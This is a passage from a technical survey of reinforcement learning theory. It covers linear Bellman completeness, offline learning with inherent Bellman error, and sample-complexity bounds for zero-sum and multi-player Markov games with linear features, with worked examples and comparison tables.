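When transitions are deterministic, the learner's efficiency no longer depends on the number of actions. *Computationally Efficient RL under Linear Bellman Completeness for Deterministic Dynamics* (Wu, Sekhari and colleagues, 2024) shows this while allowing random starting states and random rewards. The learner estimates the rewards and the next values in separate regressions. The targets in the second regression contain no noise, because each state and action has only one possible next state. By completeness, some linear function fits all these targets exactly, so the fit is exact for every feature vector in the span of those already observed.

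Outside the span the learner has no information, so the algorithm adds Gaussian noise to the weights there, which makes it optimistic often enough to explore. The scale of the noise must grow exponentially with the number of remaining steps, and for $d = H = 10$ it can reach roughly $10^{25}$ at the first step. If noise this large affected the directions already learned, it would ruin the estimates, and the learner could not clip them.

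Confined to the unknown directions, the noise does little damage. An episode either stays within the span at every step, and then the predictions of future values are exact, or it leaves the span at some step and adds a dimension there. The second case can occur at most $dH$ times, or 100 times in the example, and costs at most $H$ each time. With known rewards the regret would be of order $dH^2$, almost independent of the number of episodes. Random rewards raise it to

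$$d^{5/2}H^{5/2} + d^2H^{3/2}\sqrt K,$$

and the learner needs about $d^4H^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes for an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy.

Wu and colleagues do not bound the length of the weight vectors, but the work on ELEANOR and the work on few actions do. A backup can lengthen these vectors even in a tabular MDP. If $S$ states all lead to one final state with reward 1, the weight vector of the last step has length 1 and the weight vector of the step before has length $\sqrt S$. This growth can compound over long horizons.

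The algorithm must still keep its predictions bounded at every state and action, so it needs a subroutine that finds the largest prediction $\langle\phi(s,a),\theta\rangle$ over the whole state space, which may be infeasible when that space is large. Mhammedi and colleagues remove this subroutine in their 2026 algorithm, which only has to find the best action in a given state. With finitely many actions it can try them all, so the method runs in polynomial time.

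The algorithm works forwards through the steps and builds a set of policies that together visit all reachable directions of feature space. At each step it looks for a policy whose features often fall outside the subspace found so far. When it finds one, it draws samples from this policy and adds to the subspace a direction that later samples will span with high probability. Such a direction exists because among $n+1$ independent samples, at most $d$ can lie outside the span of the others, so a new sample lies outside the span of the previous $n$ with probability at most $d/(n+1)$. The subspace can grow at most $d$ times per step.

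The search uses the same noise-free regression as before, so its errors on the covered directions are zero and do not compound. Once the cover is complete, the learner estimates the reward weights from noisy data and plans as if the estimates were correct. It needs a bound only on the length of the reward weights.

The number of episodes is polynomial in $d$, $H$ and $1/\varepsilon$, but large. A single test for new directions takes on the order of $d^6H^6/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, about $10^{14}$ for $d = H = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. According to Mhammedi and colleagues, it is still an open question whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for random transitions and many actions.

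### What one more feature can do

Adding features can break completeness, as in the fork whose two end states need to share a feature. This makes it harder to make the exploration bonus linear in the example with $x_0$, $x_1$ and $x_2$. If we include $|\phi|$ as a second feature in those states, the bonus becomes linear, but completeness then requires its backup to be linear too. The backup is 1 for one starting action and 2 for the other, so the starting state needs another feature to tell the two apart. If the example had an earlier step, the new feature would create new linear functions whose backups must also be linear at that step, and so on back to the first step.

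Adding features preserves both linear transitions and all-policy linearity, and the only drawback is a larger $d$. Adding a feature can break completeness, however, and value iteration may then diverge on a problem that was solvable before.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

A small inherent Bellman error costs more when the learner cannot choose its data. In online play the loss grows in proportion to $\mathcal I$. With a fixed dataset of $n$ transitions, *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning* gives a polynomial-time algorithm whose policy falls short of any policy $\pi$ by at most

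$$C_\pi\cdot\mathrm{poly}(d,H)\cdot\Big(\sqrt{\mathcal I} + \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\Big),$$

where $C_\pi$ measures how well the data cover the average features that $\pi$ visits. If $\mathcal I = 0.0001$, its square root is 100 times larger. Even for $\mathcal I = 0$, this was the first guarantee under completeness that needs the data to cover only the policy we compare with.

The square root comes from a trade-off in how much noise the algorithm adds to its policies. The algorithm alternates between evaluating a policy pessimistically and improving it, and evaluation requires backups under that policy to be nearly linear. When $\mathcal I > 0$, backups under greedy policies can be far from linear, so the algorithm perturbs the weights with noise of size $\sigma$ before it picks the best action. Backups under the resulting policy are linear up to an error proportional to $\mathcal I/\sigma$, but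 the noise adds a loss proportional to $\sigma$. Setting $\sigma = \sqrt{\mathcal I}$ minimizes the sum up to a constant factor and makes it proportional to $\sqrt{\mathcal I}$.

No algorithm can do better, even with $d = H = 2$ and four actions. The idea behind the lower bound is that two states can look almost identical and still call for opposite greedy choices. Suppose the second step takes place in $x$ or $x'$, and the data do not show which:

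| | Action 0 | Action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Features in $x$ | $(1,\ 1-\mathcal I/2)$ | $(-1,\ 1+\mathcal I/2)$ |
| Features in $x'$ | $(1,\ 1+\mathcal I/2)$ | $(-1,\ 1-\mathcal I/2)$ |

The data determine that the second reward weight is 1 but not whether the first is $1$ or $-1$. A policy that tosses a fair coin to choose its action has average features $(0,1)$ and earns 1 in every case. A greedy policy that uses the known weight takes action 1 in $x$ and action 0 in $x'$. If the first weight is 1 and the state is $x$, it earns only $\mathcal I/2$.

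Tossing a coin solves this example, but the full construction adds states where the gap in the second feature is $2\mathcal I$, $3\mathcal I$ and so on up to about $\sqrt{\mathcal I}$. Exploiting the gap is dangerous near the beginning of this list, while a policy that ignores it near the end loses about $\sqrt{\mathcal I}$. Since neighbouring states are hard to distinguish, the policy cannot switch abruptly from ignoring the gap to exploiting it, so it loses about $\sqrt{\mathcal I}$ somewhere. The comparison policy in this construction is not optimal, and it is an open question whether the loss becomes proportional to $\mathcal I$ when the data cover an optimal policy.

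### Two kinds of closure in zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game, the counterpart of completeness replaces the maximum by the minimax value. For every $w$, the function

$$r_h(s,a,b) + \mathbb E_{s'}\Big[\max_p\min_{b'}\sum_{a'}p(a')\langle\phi(s',a',b'),w\rangle\Big]$$

must be linear in $\phi(s,a,b)$. With a simulator this is enough to find an equilibrium in polynomial time, because the recursion for $E_h$ is the same as in an MDP. If both players use the minimax strategies of $\hat Q$, the duality gap is at most $4HE_1$.

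Minimax closure also suffices for online learning when the learner controls only one player. In *Towards General Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2021), the max-player chooses the most optimistic function that fits the data and plays its minimax strategy. As with linear $Q^*$ and $V^*$, the max-player then earns nearly the equilibrium value on average. In linear Markov games, the regret bound is smaller than that of Xie and colleagues by a factor of $\sqrt d$.

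To find an equilibrium online, the learner must also discover how an opponent could exploit its strategy $\mu$. The natural tool is regression on best-response values, which uses the backup

$$r_h(s,a,b) + \mathbb E_{s'}\Big[\min_{b'}\mathbb E_{a'\sim\mu(s')}\langle\phi(s',a',b'),w\rangle\Big].$$

This backup can be nonlinear under minimax closure, even when $\mu$ is the minimax strategy of a linear function. In one counterexample, the max-player chooses at step 1 between moving to an idle state, where all rewards and features are 0, and moving to a game of rock-paper-scissors. Both moves have the same features. Rock beats scissors for a stake of $w_1$, paper beats rock for $w_2$, and scissors beats paper for $w_3$. The features are the signed indicators of these three outcomes, so the stakes are the weights.

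Every choice of stakes gives a symmetric game, so its minimax value is 0, as in the idle state, and minimax closure holds. Suppose the learner believes that all stakes are 1 and mixes the three moves equally, when the true stakes are $(2,1,1)$. The opponent can play rock, which wins 2 against scissors and loses 1 against paper, for an average gain of 1/3. The best-response value is then $-1/3$ after one move and 0 after the other, and no linear function can represent both values.

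*The Power of Exploiter* by Jin, Liu and Yu (2021) therefore assumes closure under both kinds of backup. Best-response closure need hold only for the minimax strategies of functions in the class. In each episode the max-player plays the minimax strategy $\mu$ of the most optimistic plausible function, with promised value $\overline V$. A second learner, the exploiter, controls the min-player. It looks for the lowest value $\underline V$ that is plausible against $\mu$, and plays the corresponding strategy $\nu$. Since $\overline V \ge V^*$ and $\underline V \le V^{\mu,*}$,

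$$V^* - V^{\mu,*} \ \le\ \big(\overline V - V^{\mu,\nu}\big) + \big(V^{\mu,\nu} - \underline V\big).$$

Each bracket is at most a sum of regression errors along the path that $\mu$ and $\nu$ take, so playing them collects the data needed to reduce it. The learner can reuse this data when $\mu$ changes by recomputing the targets for the new $\mu$ from the same transitions. A second run with the roles reversed gives a strategy for the min-player.

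Huang and colleagues make similar assumptions when their learner controls both players. *A Self-Play Posterior Sampling Algorithm for Zero-Sum Markov Games* also needs both closures. Its algorithm draws a function at random, giving higher probability to functions that fit the data and predict a high value, whereas the other two methods search for the most optimistic function.

The next table compares these conditions on three games. The matching pennies column is for the game in which the max-player chooses between a pennies state and an idle state with the same features.

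| Backups of linear functions that must be linear | Matching pennies or idle | Rock-paper-scissors or idle | Linear Markov game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax | yes | yes | yes |
| Minimax, and best responses to minimax strategies of linear functions | yes | no | yes |
| Minimax, and best responses to every policy | no | no | yes |

The matching-pennies game passes the second test because the fair coin is a minimax strategy for all stakes, if we also use it when the stakes are 0, and every response to it earns 0. The online results assume the condition in this test, which the game shows is strictly weaker than linear transitions. The condition in the last row is much closer to a linear Markov game, by the earlier argument with two policies that differ in a single state.

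As with completeness in MDPs, adding a feature can break these conditions. If we add a feature to the matching-pennies game that equals 1 in the pennies state and 0 in the idle state, the function with weight 1 on that feature gives the two states different minimax values. Both moves at step 1 still have the same features, so even the weakest condition in the table fails.

The online algorithms also share ELEANOR's computational problem, since they search or sample from all functions that fit the data. OMNI-VI runs in polynomial time, but its bonuses require linear transitions. The closed bonus for few actions does not carry over directly to games. It works in MDPs because a maximum is a convex function of the weights, so averaging over random weights gives a positive number whenever the actions differ. A minimax value is not convex, and in rock-paper-scissors it is 0 for all stakes. The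 average is then also 0, so the bonus gives the players no reason to visit the game, even though the min-player must learn the stakes to find its equilibrium strategy. A bonus built from best-response values would be positive there, but best-response backups are not linear in this game.

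## Many players, each with their own linear features

The games so far had at most two players, and their feature maps took both players' actions as input. In the tabular case, the number of joint features $d$ grows exponentially with the number of players. With $S$ states and $m$ players who have $A$ actions each, $d = SA^m$. Ten players with 5 actions each have $5^{10}$ joint actions, about 9.8 million, so with 10 states $d$ is about 98 million.

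Zheng and Lin (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation*, cite a regret of order $\sqrt{d^3H^5K}$ for games with joint features and any number of players. With $H = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this means roughly $10^{31}$ episodes, and each additional player multiplies that number by 125. Tabular algorithms avoid this growth. The simulator algorithm of Li, Chi and colleagues finds a CCE using a number of samples that grows with the sum of the players' action counts, which is 50 here.

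### Averaging over the other players

In 2023, two groups independently proposed giving each player $i$ a separate feature map $\phi_i(s,a_i)$ of the state and that player's own action. They were Cui, Zhang and Du (2023), in *Breaking the Curse of Multiagents in a Large State Space*, and Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency*. Write $\pi_{-i}$ for the policies of everyone except player $i$. Once $\pi_{-i}$ is fixed, player $i$'s expected reward and the distribution of the next state depend only on $s$ and $a_i$. In an independent linear game, these averages are linear:

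$$\mathbb E_{a_{-i}\sim\pi_{-i}(s)}\big[r_{i,h}(s,a_i,a_{-i})\big] = \langle \phi_i(s,a_i), \theta_{i,h}^{\pi_{-i}}\rangle, \qquad \mathbb E_{a_{-i}\sim\pi_{-i}(s)}\big[P_h(s'\mid s,a_i,a_{-i})\big] = \langle \phi_i(s,a_i), \psi_{i,h}^{\pi_{-i}}(s')\rangle.$$

Only the weights $\theta$ and $\psi$ may change with $\pi_{-i}$, so player $i$ faces a linear MDP with known features while the other players keep their policies fixed. With joint features, the features of that MDP would depend on the others' policies.

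In the tabular case, $\phi_i$ has one indicator for each pair of a state and player $i$'s own action. In the example with 10 states, that is 50 features per player, or 500 for all ten players, compared with 98 million for indicators over states and joint actions.

Features can also make a large action set manageable. In a congestion game, each player picks a set of facilities, such as the roads of a route, and the reward from each road depends on how many players use it. Given the others' policies, the expected reward of a route is the sum of the expected rewards of its roads, so one feature per road is enough. With 20 roads, a player needs only 20 features but could have up to about a million routes.

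### Which policies the others may play

Congestion games have a single state. In games with many states, whether the averages are linear may depend on the other players' policies.

Suppose two players play matching pennies in one of 1,000 rooms that differ only in colour, and after each step they move to a random room. Two joint features describe this game, one that equals 1 if the sides match and one that always equals 1. If each player has their own features instead, the natural choice is one indicator for heads and one for tails. If the min-player shows heads with probability $q$ in every room, heads is worth $q$ to the max-player and tails $1-q$, which is linear in these features. If the min-player uses a different $q$ in each room, heads has a different value in each room, and two weights cannot represent 1,000 values.

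Wang and colleagues prove in an appendix that this problem is general. Suppose the averages are linear for *every* policy of the others, and take two policies that differ only in state $x$. In all other states, both policies give player $i$ the same probability of reaching a given next state, so the difference between the two weight vectors for that probability is orthogonal to the features of all states except $x$. If the others' actions in $x$ affect the transition, then for a suitable pair of policies this difference is not orthogonal to $\phi_i(x,a_i)$ for some action $a_i$. That feature vector therefore lies outside the span of the features of all other states.

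At most $d$ states can have such a feature vector. Across all players, at most $dm$ states have transitions that depend on anyone's action, and Wang and colleagues call such a game "essentially tabular". The same argument applies to rewards, so in the game with 1,000 rooms each player would need at least 1,000 features. Here, comparing two policies that differ in one state restricts the transitions and rewards that follow from that state, whereas the earlier comparison restricted the transitions into it.

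Both groups therefore require linearity only for some policies. Wang and colleagues use linear argmax policies, which choose the action with the largest $\langle\phi_i(s,a_i),w\rangle$ for some weight vector $w$. In the rooms, the features do not depend on the colour, so with a fixed tie-breaking rule these policies don't either. When the opponents play such policies, player $i$'s best-response values are linear, so some linear argmax policy is a best response. The restriction therefore does not weaken the equilibrium, because a player who cannot gain by switching to a linear argmax policy cannot gain by any other deviation.

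Cui and colleagues require linearity only for the policies that their algorithm has to evaluate, although Viano, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation*, describe the assumption as covering any Markov policy. The set of policies depends on the players' learning rule. For a standard rule, Wang and colleagues work out that a policy in the set chooses actions with probabilities proportional to the exponential of a sum of many truncated estimates. Describing such a policy takes many weight vectors and a $d\times d$ matrix, while a linear argmax policy needs only one vector. Wang and colleagues therefore regard their own class as simpler. Because the two sets of policies are different, neither paper's bound strictly improves on the other's.

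| Source | Linearity must hold when the others play | Do two features per player suffice for the 1,000 rooms? |
|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | policies the algorithm evaluates | yes |
| Wang and colleagues | linear argmax policies | yes |
| Viano and colleagues | one given equilibrium | yes |
| Any policy allowed | every Markov policy | no, at least 1,000 |

The definition of Cui and colleagues also allows for approximation errors. It uses a linear function fitted to data from one policy and measures the function's average prediction error under another policy. If this error is at most $\nu$, the final policy's gap grows by about $\nu H$. This term lacks the factor $\sqrt d$ from the work on nearly linear values because $\nu$ already includes any error from applying the fit to a different policy.

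Both groups assume a linear model, not just linear values. Their conditions apply to the backup of every bounded function of the next state, so the averaged transitions must be linear by the indicator argument. Wang and colleagues state that with one player their assumption is strictly weaker than a linear MDP, but by the same argument the two coincide, apart from bounds on the length of the weights. The assumption is weaker than linear transitions for all players only because it limits what the other players may do.

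### Learning while the others change

Unlike OMNI-VI, a learner with separate features cannot simply reuse its old data, because an old observation reflects what the others were doing at the time. When they change their policies, the weights change too, and the old data give the wrong regression. Both groups solve this by storing policies instead of data, a technique called policy replay:

1. The players keep a list of the policies they have learned. To collect data about step $h$, they follow a random policy from the list up to that step, so that they reach the states that earlier policies visited.
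2. They work backwards from the last step. At step $h$, they hold the value estimates for step $h+1$ fixed and play many rounds. In each round, every player fits a linear function of $\phi_i$ to the reward plus the estimated next value, and uses it to shift towards actions that do well against the others' current strategies.
3. The average of the strategies from all rounds becomes the joint policy for step $h$. Each player estimates its value, adds a bonus for exploration, and moves on to step $h-1$.
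4. The players add the new policy to the list and start again.

Step 2 uses a no-regret algorithm, which guarantees that a player's average payoff over the rounds is almost as high as that of the best single action in hindsight. When every player has this guarantee, the average of their joint strategies over the rounds is an approximate CCE, because no player can gain much by committing to a fixed action against it. Each player compares only its own $A$ actions, so nobody has to list the joint actions. The goal is a CCE because finding a Nash equilibrium can take exponentially many samples in $m$.

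The regret has to be small in every state at once, because later policies may visit different states. Running a separate algorithm in each state would achieve this, but it could produce strategies outside the class for which the averages are linear. Wang and colleagues instead add up the weight vectors estimated in past rounds, add a random vector, and play the action with the highest resulting value. They use the same random draw in every state, so the strategy is a mixture of linear argmax policies. The averages are still linear for such a mixture, because an average of linear functions is linear.

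Their algorithm finds an $\varepsilon$-approximate CCE in polynomial time from about

$$\frac{d^4H^6m^2A^5}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes. A simpler version, which retrains after every iteration, needs a number of episodes proportional to $1/\varepsilon^4$. The faster version retrains only when the new data add substantially to the directions already explored, which happens about $dmH$ times, up to a logarithmic factor. The factor $A^5$ arises because the players explore by choosing their own actions uniformly at random. Each player needs to observe only the state and its own actions and rewards, apart from a one-bit signal that announces retraining.

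Cui and colleagues keep all strategies fixed for a batch of episodes in every round. Each player can then estimate the payoffs of all its actions without choosing them uniformly, so the bound has no polynomial factor of $A$. The batches raise the power of $1/\varepsilon$, and the bound is

$$\frac{d^4H^{10}m^4}{\varepsilon^4}.$$

For 10 players with 5 actions each, 10 states, $H = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this bound is $6\cdot10^{24}$ episodes, and that of Wang and colleagues is $2\cdot10^{20}$. If $d$ stays at 50, the first bound becomes the smaller of the two once each player has about 40 actions. Both are far below the $10^{31}$ for joint features but still enormous. Both papers also give a tabular algorithm that uses no features, and its bound of $H^6S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ is only $5\cdot10^{10}$ here.

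Markov potential games allow a more direct approach. In these games, a single function of all players' policies, the potential, rises by exactly the amount that any one player gains by changing policy. Cui and colleagues let the players improve one at a time, each solving an ordinary linear MDP while the others keep their policies fixed. The potential is at most $mH$, so at most $mH/\varepsilon$ improvements of size $\varepsilon$ are possible, and when no such improvement remains the players are at an approximate Nash equilibrium. The algorithm needs about $m^2H^7d^4/\varepsilon^3$ episodes. For congestion games with $F$ facilities the bound is $m^2F^2/\varepsilon^3$, compared with $m^{12}F^6/\varepsilon^6$ for the previous best decentralised algorithm. With 10 players, 20 facilities and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound falls from more than $10^{25}$ rounds to 40 million.

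### Better bounds in 2024

The two 2023 bounds left open whether a learner could achieve the $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate without a polynomial factor of $A$. Dai, Cui and Du (2024) achieved this for online play in *Refined Sample Complexity for Markov Games with Independent Linear Function Approximation*. Wang and colleagues' algorithm needs a fixed upper bound on how much each player could still gain. Computing one without uniform exploration would require solving an open problem about linear bandits whose rewards an adversary chooses. Dai and colleagues show that a random upper bound is enough if it holds with high probability and is small on average. Their estimates are occasionally far off, so they add an action-dependent bonus to cover these rare errors.

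Fan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *RL in Markov Games with Independent Function Approximation*, assume a simulator that can return to states the players have already visited. Each player keeps a small set of states and own actions whose features cover the rest. When the other players change their strategies, the learner queries the same pairs again with actions drawn from the new strategies, which avoids the problem of outdated data. If a simulated path reaches a state that some player's set does not cover, the player adds it and learning restarts, at most about $mdH$ times. Before it stops, the algorithm simulates an approximate best response for each player, because a deviating player may reach states that the learned policy never visits.

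The following table gives the bounds and their size in the example with ten players and $d = 50$, without constants or other logarithmic factors.

| Source | Access | Samples | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | online | $d^4H^{10}m^4/\varepsilon^4$ | $6\cdot10^{24}$ |
| Wang and colleagues | online | $d^4H^6m^2A^5/\varepsilon^2$ | $2\cdot10^{20}$ |
| Dai and colleagues | online | $d^5H^6m^4\log S/\varepsilon^2$ | $7\cdot10^{20}$ |
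| Fan and colleagues | simulator, visited states | $d^3H^6m^2\min\{\log S/d,\,A\}/\varepsilon^2$ | $6\cdot10^{13}$ |
| Fan and colleagues | simulator, any state | $d^2H^5m\min\{dH^2/\varepsilon^2,\,\log S/d,\,A\}/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^{10}$ |

With 5 actions, Dai and colleagues' bound is no better than Wang and colleagues'. If $d$ stays at 50, the Dai bound is smaller when there are 7 or more actions.

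When the state space is infinite, the $\log S$ term makes the bound of Dai and colleagues infinite, and the bounds of Fan and colleagues again depend polynomially on $A$ or need a higher power of $1/\varepsilon$. Both groups left open the problem of removing $\log S$ while keeping the other advantages. Fan and colleagues also show that if the largest approximation error over all states and actions is $\nu$, the gap grows by at most $3\nu\sqrt d H$, with the same $\sqrt d$ factor as for a single learner.

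### Games whose transitions may shift

Players who train in a simulator may later face somewhat different transitions. In a robust Markov game, each player maximises its expected reward under the worst transitions within some distance $\sigma_i$ of the simulated ones. Zheng and Lin study such games with joint features and show that online learning can be impossible, because the worst transitions may lead to states that never occur in training. In some games, every algorithm has regret of order $\sigma HK$, where $\sigma$ is the distance for both players and $K$ is the number of episodes.

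Zheng and Lin therefore assume that at every step some state is worth 0 to every player under all policies, such as a state of permanent failure. The worst-case transitions then reach only states that the simulated transitions can also reach. Under this and further conditions on the features, their algorithm has regret of order $dH\min\{H, 1/\min_i\sigma_i\}\sqrt K$. Since $d$ is the number of joint features, the bound still grows exponentially with the number of players in the tabular case.

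Gai and Shi (2026), in *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games*, give each player separate features. Their algorithm finds a robust CCE from about $H^9d^3/\varepsilon^4$ simulator queries. Their online version has regret $dAH^2\sqrt T$ over $T$ episodes. It trains the players under shifted transitions that approximate the worst case, so they see the states that the worst case leads to.

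This result's weakness is that it assumes linear averages for *every* joint policy. By the argument of Wang and colleagues, this makes the simulated game essentially tabular, although Gai and Shi present the theorem as one for large or infinite state spaces. They also call the assumption strictly weaker than the joint linearity of Zheng and Lin, but the matching-pennies rooms are a counterexample because they have two joint features and at least 1,000 separate ones. The theorem would cover many more games if its proof needed linearity only for the policies the algorithm produces.

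### Copying an equilibrium

In imitation learning, the learner does not see rewards and tries to copy experts who play a Nash equilibrium. Viano and colleagues need the averages to be linear only when the other players follow the expert's policy, which is a much weaker requirement because it concerns a single policy. They also assume that softmax policies with linear features can approximate the expert's policy arbitrarily well.

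The simplest method is behavioural cloning, which chooses the policy that makes the recorded expert actions most likely. It can fail for the same reason that equilibrium data were not enough in the one-step game with a missing payoff. An opponent who deviates may lead the game into states that the experts never visit, where the cloned policy may play badly. With linear features, success depends on whether the data cover the feature directions that a deviating player can reach. If $C$ measures how poorly the data cover these directions and $B$ bounds the length of the weights, cloning needs about $H^5C^2dB^2/\varepsilon^2$ recorded games, and $C$ can be infinite.

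If the learner can query the expert in any state it reaches, $C$ no longer matters. The learner fixes one player to the expert's policy and lets the other explore with LSVI-UCB, with all rewards set to 0 so that only the exploration bonus guides it. It records the expert's actions in the states visited, trains a policy to imitate them, and then repeats this with the roles reversed. Because one player always follows the expert, the other faces a linear MDP. About $H^6d^4B^4/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough, regardless of the number of states.

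Viano and colleagues tested both methods on a $3\times3$ grid where two players race to a goal, with 72 states and 4 actions per player. Cloning fitted the data perfectly with the 288 tabular features and with 80 features based on the players' relative positions, but did not reach an equilibrium with either. It reached one with 262 features from a linear neural network. The interactive method worked with both the tabular and the relative features, and converged faster with the relative ones.

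They also tried a version with deep networks. In Tic-Tac-Toe it approached an equilibrium and cloning did not. In Connect4, where the first player can force a win, the learned first player won the following share of games:

| Opponent | With exploration | Cloning only |
|---|---|---|
| approximate best response | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| optimal solver, noise level 1 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| noise level 2 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
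| noise level 3 | 0.81 | 0.21 |
| noise level 4 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| noise level 5 | 0.97 | 0.54 |

Exploration helps against every opponent, but the learned player still loses or draws most games against a strong one. The theorems do not cover this version because its features change during training.

### Linear values instead of a linear model

Fan and colleagues ended their paper by asking whether players with separate features can learn under weaker assumptions. The natural candidate is to assume only that each player's own value function $Q_i^\pi(s,a_i)$ is linear in $\phi_i$, without assuming that the averaged transitions are linear too. No paper appears to have answered the question since. Gai and Shi still assume linear averaged transitions, as do Viano and colleagues.

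The policies must still be restricted if we assume linear values instead of a linear model. Suppose $Q_i^\pi$ is linear for every joint policy, and take two policies of the other players that differ only in state $x$ at step $h$. The values at step $h$ then differ only in $x$, so the argument of Wang and colleagues applies again, and the other players' current actions can affect player $i$'s value in at most $d$ states.

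Wang and colleagues had already proved a partial result in 2023 for a restricted class of policies. Their second algorithm requires the Bellman backups of functions in a player's class to stay in that class, but places no condition on the backups of other functions. It also requires a bound on how long exploration can keep producing unexpected results. In each round, every player draws a policy for the whole game at random. Each player then estimates the value of each of its own policies while the others' policies are held fixed, and raises the probability of the better ones. The algorithm needs polynomially many samples, but every player has to maintain a probability for each policy in its class.

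The resulting equilibrium is weaker than a CCE because it rules out gains only from deviations within the class. Wang and colleagues give a game in which no player gains by switching to another Markov policy, but some player could gain $H/4$ by using the history of play to infer which policies the others have drawn.

With a simulator, the two-player method suggests a way to improve the algorithm of Fan and colleagues. The learner would replace the algorithm's estimated next value with the return from simulating the policies already chosen for later steps. The regression would then need linear values only for the policies that the algorithm plays, and the no-regret argument would still give an approximate CCE at each step. Online, the players can't return to the same states to collect new returns after the others change their policies. The single-player algorithms that work without a simulator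 skip states where the choice of action doesn't matter, but with several players, whether one player's choice matters can depend on what the others do.
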